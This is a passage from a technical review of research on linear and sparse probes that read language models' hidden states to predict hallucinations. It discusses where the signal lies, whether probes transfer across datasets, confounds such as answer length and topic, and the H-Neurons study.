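
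The signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began its reply, and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again near the end of the response, but not as high. Probes on the exact answer detected errors considerably better than probes on the final token, and better than detectors based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. Earlier studies that probed only the last token had therefore underestimated how much the hidden states reveal. A plausible reason for the peak is that a later token's hidden state mostly serves to predict what comes next, and by then the model may be writing about something else.

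The probes did not transfer well between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, most scores were above chance, but a detector that used only the model's output probabilities did about as well on most pairs of datasets. The above-chance scores are therefore weak evidence of a general truthfulness signal. Probes clearly beat this baseline mainly when the two tasks required similar skills, such as factual recall or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. Each probe may instead have learned the signs of failure typical of its task, which need not involve any representation of truth.

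They also sampled 30 responses to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. On some questions the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. On others it alternated between a correct and an incorrect answer, or gave many different answers, none of them dominant. Probes on the hidden states of a single response could predict which pattern the question belonged to. This is useful because a model that gives many different answers probably needs an outside source, while one that alternates between two may only need help choosing.

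In the last experiment, a probe scored all 30 responses to a question and selected the one it rated most likely to be correct. This was more accurate than taking the model's most probable response, a random response or the most common answer. The improvement was largest on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. On some questions, the model gave one wrong answer most of the time and the right one only occasionally, and the probe often selected the right one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* takes its title from this gap between what the hidden states encode and what the model outputs, which a later section examines. The method can only choose among answers the model produces, so it fails if none of the 30 is correct. The probe had also learned from labelled answers to similar questions, which gave it information about typical errors that the model did not have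 when it answered.

### Before the answer and at the answer

The hidden state at the end of the question can reflect how hard the question is and how much the model has learned about the question's subject. At the answer, it can also reflect which answer the model gave. Comparing probes at the two positions shows how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, made this comparison on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They adapted the attention-pooling probe of CH-Wang and colleagues, described earlier, to average over the tokens of the prompt. They also changed what the probe has to predict. A model that samples its words may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so before it answers there is only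 a probability of error:

p* = Σₐ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

Here x is the prompt, p(a | x) is the model's probability of giving answer a, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A label taken from one response can badly misrepresent how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20 per cent of the time and spreads the other 80 per cent over dozens of wrong ones. Its most likely answer is correct, so the usual label is "sound", even though four out of five sampled answers are wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the fraction that were wrong. With this target, the probe's AUROC before the answer improved or stayed the same for every model and dataset.

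The table averages their results over the five models, using the same type of probe and training target at both stages.

| Dataset | AUROC before the answer | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.72 |

On Natural Questions, which has short factual answers, the generated answer added almost nothing. It added more on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts and can make mistakes in doing so. These figures are only indirect evidence about closed-book answering, because SQuAD and HotpotQA were written around Wikipedia passages and Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe some of their prompts as long. The probe after the answer pooled over many tokens rather than targeting the exact answer, so it may have missed part of the improvement that Orgad and colleagues found.

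A probe that reads only the question could be detecting difficulty that anyone could see. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with a very simple probe. They averaged the hidden states of questions a model went on to answer correctly, averaged those of questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

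w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The probe scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along w. A baseline classifier used only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, so it had no information about the answering model's internal states. Both were trained on trivia questions and tested on other topics. The figures are AUROC, averaged here over the six models tested.

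| Test questions | Question-text classifier | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the hidden-state direction, even though it had no access to the model's hidden states. Much of what a question-only probe detects on familiar material is therefore also present in the question's text. The hidden-state direction generalised better to new factual topics, which suggests that it also carries information about what this model has learned. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text classifier was a fitted logistic regression, which can overfit to the topics of its training questions more easily than the direction, a difference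 of two averages. Neither method predicted success on the maths problems, where errors often arise during the calculation, after the probe reads the state.

How well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer correctly depends on the kind of question. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier reading only the text had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. A puzzle's wording shows how hard it is, while the difficulty of a medical question depends mainly on whether the model has learned the fact. *HARISSA* also found that the hidden state after the answer predicted correctness better than the state before it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that even prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests, so it removed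 the linear effect of length from the hidden states before probing them.

Probes can also be applied while a model is reasoning, before it states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this 48 tokens into the reasoning of a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a word-count classifier on the same visible text. However, a fine-tuned language model reading the text did about as well as the probe when comparing different questions. The probe still found some signal when comparing two answers to the same question, which is stronger evidence because the question's difficulty is the same for both. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong,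 so the estimates are imprecise.

### Errors that look like recall

If a question-only probe mainly registers whether the model has learned much about the subject, it should fail when the model knows a lot about the subject but still answers incorrectly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland only because Portland is a plausible city. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong association between the two names, which often occur together in its training data. Cheang and colleagues call the first error an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated hallucination.

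They took facts about people from the database Wikidata and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences naming a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions for the next token changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the new distribution Q:

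JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence between the two distributions is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as they differ more. An error counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 completions by Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated. Mistral-7B's counts were similar.

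Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at each stage that the researchers examined. In both groups, the hidden states at the person's name had similar magnitudes, and the middle layers passed much information from the name to the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the prompt then spread out, because each carried details of a different person. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) had fallen to about 0.2. The average stayed near 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Their states carried little information about the person to separate them, so they formed a cluster that depended mostly on the wording of the prompt.

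Cheang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama, the coefficient between hallucinations and correct answers was 0.40 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.002 for associated ones. The overlap also shows in the AUROC of detectors trained to tell each kind of error from correct answers, given here for Llama-3-8B.

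| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral-7B, the scores from the hidden state at the end of the prompt were 0.92 and 0.63. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed didn't solve the problem either, because the model tends to repeat an associated error as consistently as a correct answer. The scores for Llama with this method were 0.84 and 0.62.

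A detector that uses only page views, a measure of how famous a person is, detects unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as a probe with access to thousands of internal numbers. For the least-viewed people, 94 per cent of Llama's completions were unassociated hallucinations. For the most-viewed, 52 per cent were correct, 34 per cent were unassociated hallucinations and 14 per cent were associated ones.

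An overall score can hide this weakness. Since 84 per cent of Llama's errors were unassociated, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest would score 0.89 on all errors together. It would still be unreliable on the mistakes a model makes about famous people.

### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and carry little information about whether the answer is true. Recall and truth usually go together, because a strong association learned from a large body of text is right more often than a guess. A probe could therefore predict correctness well without detecting a representation of truth. The same alternative explanation applies to H-Neurons, the neurons that a sparse probe selects as predictors of hallucination, and to sparse autoencoder features that respond to whether a model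 recognises a name.

Some of the overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined their groups. They counted an error as associated if it depended on the person's name as strongly as the average correct answer does. They acknowledge that similar attention patterns were therefore to be expected, so they also altered the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, which affected correct answers and associated errors similarly. But a group chosen to match correct answers on one aspect of recall will probably match them on related aspects too.

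The strongest reply is that all three of their probes read the prompt, before the model has produced any of its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the exact answer. A model may represent "Obama" and "Chicago" strongly at the end of the question, but the conflict between "born in Chicago" and other stored facts may appear in its internal states only after it has produced the city. Repeating the comparison of associated errors and correct answers at the exact answer token would test this.

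The experiment with 30 sampled answers is also evidence against a pure recall account. All the answers to a question concern the same subject, so fame and difficulty cannot explain why the probe scores one answer higher than another. The probe often selected the correct answer even on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong one. If the probe measured only how strongly each answer is associated with the subject, it should have selected the wrong answer, because the more frequent answer should have the stronger association.

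*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on questions whose possible answers were in the prompt, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model on every benchmark tested, and the second was often more than 90 per cent accurate. The hidden states thus sometimes carried information about the correct option when the model chose a different one. But each probe was trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned how that benchmark's correct options tend to be worded.

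Even in Cheang and colleagues' data, the probe at the end of the prompt distinguished associated errors from correct answers better than chance, at 0.69, while answer probability and fame did not. The true signal may be somewhat stronger, because the probe had 2,000 training examples, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and Rathmayr and colleagues' results on retrieved documents show how much memorisation can weaken a probe under such conditions. On present evidence, before the answer begins, closed-book probes mostly detect the strength of recall. At the answer, they probably detect something more specific to that answer, though nobody has shown that it is a general representation of truth.

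### Confident errors

The distinction matters most for confident errors. *HACK* (2025) singles out cases in which a model has the correct knowledge but gives a wrong answer with high certainty. Output probabilities do little to expose these errors because the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether probes can find mistakes among confident answers in financial question answering, where errors often arise in multi-step calculations.

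Question-only probes can give high scores to wrong answers when the model is confident. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest on their direction, below those it attempted and got wrong. They suggest that the direction could be read as a measure of confidence. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers came from Mistral-7B, which gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The model had evidently learned enough about Milne to come close, and the high score reflected that.

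*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models learn to express uncertainty, confident errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Cheang and colleagues' last experiment suggests how large this shift could be. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. On new questions, the model declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones, close to the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. If these rates held across the whole dataset, associated hallucinations would rise from 16 per cent of all errors to 43 per cent of those that remained.

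## Tests on data the probe was not trained on

Most of the scores reported so far come from testing a probe on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. These share the topics, prompt format and annotators of the training examples, so a probe can score well by using anything that happens to accompany hallucination in that dataset, such as an obscure subject or a long answer. A transfer test, in which the probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another, can expose this reliance.

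Neither success nor failure on new data is conclusive. A probe can succeed by relying on a confound (a property that predicts the label but isn't what the probe is meant to detect) if the training and test data share it. It can fail even though a general signal exists, because it learned a clue specific to the training data that worked equally well there. It may also rank the new examples correctly but place nearly all of them on one side of its threshold, which sharply lowers F1 but leaves AUROC unchanged.

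### Planted errors and new tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of transfer test on their Llama-2-13B probes. In the first, they trained probes on planted errors and tested them on the model's own errors, and also did the reverse. The table gives F1 for whole responses, along with the score for flagging every response, calculated from the base rates as before.

| Test data | Flag everything | Trained on the other kind of error | Trained on the same kind |
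|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, model's own errors | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dialogue replies, model's own errors | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions, model's own errors | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| News summaries, planted errors | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue replies, planted errors | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions, planted errors | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On dialogue and restaurant data, a probe trained on planted errors detects the model's own errors no better than blind flagging. On news summaries, it achieves about 70 per cent of the improvement that comes from training on the model's own errors, even though it had fewer than half as many training examples.

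In the other direction, two of the three results are encouraging. Probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on planted errors in dialogue and restaurants, far above the 0.67 for blind flagging. Because the experimenters planted these errors by changing the source, the wording of a response gives little away, and the probe must register something about how the response relates to the source. (Restaurants are a slightly weaker case, because deleting attributes shortens the list, and a short list is itself a clue.)

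The F1 of 0.17 on news summaries is far worse than blind flagging. If the probe's flags were at least as accurate as chance, it detected only about one in ten planted errors. The probe was trained on summaries written by Llama-2 but tested on summaries written and edited by people, so the hidden states may have shifted towards those it classifies as supported. F1 doesn't measure whether the probe still ranked unsupported summaries above supported ones. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that their annotation instructions differed from those used for the edited summaries.

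The second kind of test used probes trained on one task to make predictions on another. All the probes were trained on the same amount of data, which was less than the full set, so the scores in the last column are slightly lower than those above.

| Test task | Flag everything | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.44 | 0.67 (dialogue), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
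| Dialogue replies | 0.82 | 0.84 (news), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.70 | 0.06 (news), 0.71 (dialogue) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe these results as a lack of generalisation. For dialogue and restaurants, the failure looks worse when the raw scores are compared with the baseline. An F1 of 0.84 on dialogue is only 0.02 higher than flagging replies blindly would score, and a test set of about 185 replies is too small to establish that difference. The probe that scored 0.06 flagged hardly any restaurant descriptions.

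News summaries are an exception. Probes trained without any scored 0.65 to 0.68 on them, and their improvement over blind flagging was 81 to 92 per cent of that achieved by a probe trained on news. The signal that carries over may be the model's confidence in its own wording, because sequence log-probability also clearly beat blind flagging only on news summaries.

CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Each probe may have overfitted to confounds in its own task or dataset, in which case training on many tasks instead of two might isolate a consistent signal. Alternatively, there may be no consistent signal.

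### Training on many datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the first explanation. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a widely used truthfulness benchmark, was 82 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA items but averaged 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three kinds of task absent from training: short closed-book questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent from asking the model whether each answer was correct and 79 per cent from a probe that had also trained on the test datasets. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

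Liu and colleagues took this as support for a single direction that separates true from false across tasks. But many of the false answers came from GPT-4 or the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise such answers. Liu and colleagues also left open whether the direction influences the model's behaviour.

A year later, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion using answers that the models had generated themselves. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology and mathematics. Performance also dropped substantially when probes were trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. With a penalty that sets most weights to zero, most pairs of probes shared less than 15 per cent of the hidden-state entries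 they used. These results agree with Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer mainly between tasks requiring similar skills. Smaller changes reduce performance less, and *HACK* reports that probes lost less than 5 per cent when moved to a different prompt setting.

Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the angles between probe directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities below 0.15 between the directions for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA in two small models. The science direction improved the choice of answers on related exam subjects by 6 to 20 percentage points but did not transfer to TruthfulQA.

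These similarities are easy to misread. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the hidden states in Azizian and colleagues' main experiment, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 is a substantial overlap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, identify a further problem. The hidden states in their main experiment have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than 100 directions to any useful degree. Two probes can differ widely in the remaining directions and still make almost the same predictions. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

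cosΣ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in transfer scores between pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but all of them barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on every domain, including these answers, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that a general direction can exist even when a probe transfers poorly between two datasets.

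That inference is sound, but success after training on every domain is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it seems. Suppose w_A separates true from false in domain A, w_B does so in domain B, and the examples in each domain hardly vary along the other domain's direction. For an example h from domain A,

(w_A + w_B)·h = w_A·h + (almost a constant),

so the sum classifies domain A correctly and, by the same reasoning, domain B. One direction works everywhere although the domains share nothing. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this account. Simply adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

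Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be such a sum. They added truth directions to an internal layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the preference, while the general direction slightly weakened it. One might expect this if the model uses the specific directions and the general one is a by-product of training the probe.

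Only tests on domains left out of training can show whether a probe has found a signal shared across domains or a combination of domain-specific ones, and the two studies that included such tests produced conflicting results. They differ in the number of training datasets (41 and six) and in where the false answers came from, and either difference could explain the conflict. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that a general signal may be present even when ordinary training does not select it, though the paper studies deliberate deception. The directions that a probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training set, but a probe restricted to a suitable subset of the main directions of variation transferred almost as well as one trained on the new data.

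### Properties that usually accompany truth

Even a probe that transfers well may detect something other than truth. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), after repeating Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger Llama model. Their probes did well on new topics, but most did worse than guessing on negated statements, such as one denying that the earth orbits the sun. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data barely improved performance on negated scientific facts.

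Their more general argument is that researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth they can establish, which in practice means uncontroversial facts. Such statements, when true, are nearly always also widely believed or found in many textbooks, so training does not favour truth over these other properties. If the labellers share a misconception, "widely believed" fits the labels better than "true" does. More test statements of the same kind cannot show which property a probe detects. It would help to test statements that have only one of the properties, such as popular myths or well-established facts that few people know. The associated hallucinations in the previous section are a similar case, because they combine strong recall with a false answer, and probes read before the answer did poorly on them.

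Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested negation again, this time with a probe trained at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as truer than true ones. A probe would behave this way if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together, because it would then score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

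In the middle layers, probes with the same simple training handled negation correctly. This partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, since a probe that detected only familiar pairings could not handle negation. It also shows that a near-perfect score at an early layer can come from a feature other than truth, a reason for caution about the signal CH-Wang and colleagues found at layer 4. Even in later layers, the directions were reliable mainly for factual recall. They failed when judging a statement required intermediate results, as in counting how many cities on a list are in Germany.

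A direction can also be highly consistent across examples without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction for correct answers in two ways. The first method subtracts the hidden state for a question with no answer from the state for the same question with the correct answer. The second subtracts the average state for wrong answers instead. In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction was almost three times as consistent across examples as the second, but using it to pick answers to multiple-choice science questions gave only 28 per cent accuracy, close to guessing among four options, compared with 67 per cent for the second. The first direction had mostly captured the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong.

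### Text the model did not write

Much of this evidence comes from statements written for the experiment, which the model only reads. Researchers call such data off-policy, and they call text the model generated itself on-policy. Off-policy data is easy to produce because the experimenter can write true and false versions and knows the labels in advance. But Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of a statement the model reads and the correctness of its own output as separate questions, and Azaria and Mitchell's earlier probes lost accuracy when applied to the model's own output instead of statements it read.

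A plausible reason for the loss is that a false statement supplied by an experimenter often contains a word the model considers improbable, so a probe can learn to detect improbable words. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually assigned the wrong word a high probability. A probe trained on planted errors would then miss many real ones, which could explain why such errors were poor training data for CH-Wang and colleagues' dialogue and restaurant probes.

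Text from another model does not seem to cause the same difficulty. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes for each of five models on that model's own annotated text and tested them on text from the other four. The probes generalised strongly, and those built on larger models did better on every model's text. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's responses from the RAGTruth training data and tested on that model, AUROC fell by only about 0.02. In both studies, language models had made the errors unprompted. How an error arose may therefore matter more than which model made it, although neither study varied the two separately.

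### Task, length and topic as shortcuts

The control task described earlier does not solve the problem of confounds. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed it in 2019, summarised its result as a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that relied only on the length of the answer could have high selectivity, because length predicts hallucination in many datasets but does not predict random labels. To expose a confound, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the confound.

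Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, built a simple hallucination classifier for the RAGTruth benchmark that flags every description of structured data and nothing else. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of these descriptions, compared with about half of its summaries and answers to questions. The classifier's AUROC was 0.71, while published detectors based on internal states scored 0.70 to 0.75. Those detectors could easily have used the same shortcut, because a linear probe on the hidden state identified data description tasks without error. When each task was tested separately, the AUROC of ReDeEP, one of the published detectors, fell from 0.73 to between 0.40 and 0.64.

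This shortcut does not explain every RAGTruth result. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe scored nearly as well when they evaluated each task separately. The two studies also report different results on other datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where it scored 0.51. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on question answering from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and report scores of 0.837 to 0.943. They offer this as evidence that their probes detect more than the conventions of RAGTruth's annotators, who labelled both its training and test data.

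Length may explain some of the success on HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in HaluEval and in three other question-answering datasets. On those three, the average length of several sampled answers detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.72 for a Llama model and 0.71 for a Mistral model. Eigenscore, a detector that measures how much the hidden states of several answers differ, scored 0.75 and 0.69. Its scores were strongly correlated with length (0.83 and 0.89), so much of its apparent signal from hidden states could have come from length. Length can be an even stronger clue in longer texts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model hallucinated in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85 per cent of the longest fifth.

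Comparing only responses of similar length removes most of this clue, and Rathmayr and colleagues' probe still performed well in that comparison. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided responses into four equal groups by length, and its detector, which uses internal states, had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in each. Lengths within each group vary too little to explain scores that high. For the longest tenth of responses, the score was 0.865, but this is a rough estimate based on only 31 examples.

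For closed-book questions, the main shortcuts are in the question. A model may be good at science and poor at history, so a probe that recognises the topic will predict many of the model's errors. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to get right by luck than open ones. Incomplete answer keys create false patterns too. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as a hallucination.

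In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured the combined effect of such shortcuts. They gave each question to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier did not use Llama's hidden states, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets. Much of the performance of published probes that score around 0.80 on such data may therefore come from cues in the questions.

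Seo and colleagues then split the data so that the training and test questions came from different domains. The table shows AUROC on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions.

| Classifier | Shared domains | Separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama's hidden state | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The probe's score fell sharply, but its lead over the question-text baseline doubled. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the part of the score that reflects the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The lead measures that awareness only roughly, because AUROC values can't be added and subtracted like amounts of information, and a lead is harder to gain when the baseline is already high. Still, the lead of 0.13 on unfamiliar domains agrees with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' evidence that the hidden state adds something beyond the question's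 text.

A much simpler signal did slightly better than the probe on the separate domains. Seo and colleagues prompted Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.73. This method needs only the model's output, not its hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that beating one such signal does not show that hidden states add anything, so it requires a probe to improve on a baseline that combines several output signals.

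## Sparse probes that pick out a few neurons

A probe that reads a whole hidden state spreads its weights over thousands of numbers, so even when it predicts hallucinations well, it is hard to tell from the weights which parts of the model produce the signal. Some researchers therefore restrict the probe to a few neurons. If it still predicts well, they know at least one place where the information is, and they can check what else activates those neurons. They can also switch off or amplify those few dozen neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. A probe with few weights is also less able to memorise its training examples.

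Neurons suit sparse probes better than the entries of the hidden state do. Apart from some details of rescaling, one could rotate the hidden state's coordinates and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, so a single entry need not mean anything. This doesn't work for neurons, because the feed-forward step applies its function f to each one separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore expect single neurons to be meaningful more often than single hidden-state entries.

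### Probes with at most k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues define a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 52 million pairs and more than 900 quadrillion sets of five. They first discarded the neurons whose average activation differed least between the two classes. For small k, they then used an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights and retrained it on these, repeating this until only k remained.

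"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One of the clearest results was a neuron that is active on French text and almost nowhere else. To test whether a model relied on such a neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at zero. This raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent in the largest. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so a single neuron probably matters less in the largest. A neuron can therefore reliably indicate a property and still have almost no effect on what the model writes.

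A neuron can also score high on one feature while responding to others. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the comparison texts that they barely affected the score. A neuron that a probe selects for hallucination may likewise respond to something broader that the probe's training examples didn't include. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a search for the smallest sufficient set of neurons can skip important ones because they duplicate neurons already in the set.

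### Why the L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on one layer at a time. A search across all layers covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a common solution is to make the selection part of training. The probe minimises its ordinary loss plus a charge for the total size of its weights, known as the L1 penalty:

loss(θ) + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

Here θⱼ is the weight on neuron j, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of weight. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) named this method the lasso and explained why it leaves many weights at exactly zero.

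If a neuron's weight is zero, moving the weight a tiny distance ε in the more useful direction lowers the loss by about gε, where g measures how much the neuron would improve the prediction, given the neurons already in use. The same move raises the L1 penalty by λε, so it is worthwhile only if g is greater than λ. Otherwise, the weight stays at exactly zero. The more familiar L2 penalty is λθ², where θ is the weight, so a tiny move adds only λε². This is much smaller than gε, so almost every neuron gets at least a small weight.

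When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero, while the L2 penalty divides all weights by the same number. Suppose the weights without a penalty would be 3, 0.8 and −0.3. A lasso that moves each weight by up to 1 gives 2, 0 and 0. An L2 penalty that halves the weights gives 1.5, 0.4 and −0.15, so all three predictors remain in use.

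A weight of zero doesn't show that a neuron lacks the information, because the probe may have used a correlated neuron instead. If two neurons always have the same activation, the loss and the L1 penalty depend only on the sum of their weights, as long as neither weight is negative. A weight of 2 on either neuron is then exactly as good as a weight of 1 on each. When two neurons are only nearly identical, small chance variations in the data can determine which one the probe keeps. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) later tested for this weakness in the best-known application of the method to hallucination.

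### The training data for H-Neurons

That application dates from December 2025, when *H-Neurons*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, used an L1 probe to look for neurons that predict errors in closed-book answering. The paper covers six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. It defines an H-Neuron as a neuron that has a positive weight in the probe.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten responses to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Declining to answer did not count as being wrong. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. The filter removes questions that the model got right or wrong by luck, so the probe gets cleaner labels than it would from a single response to each question.

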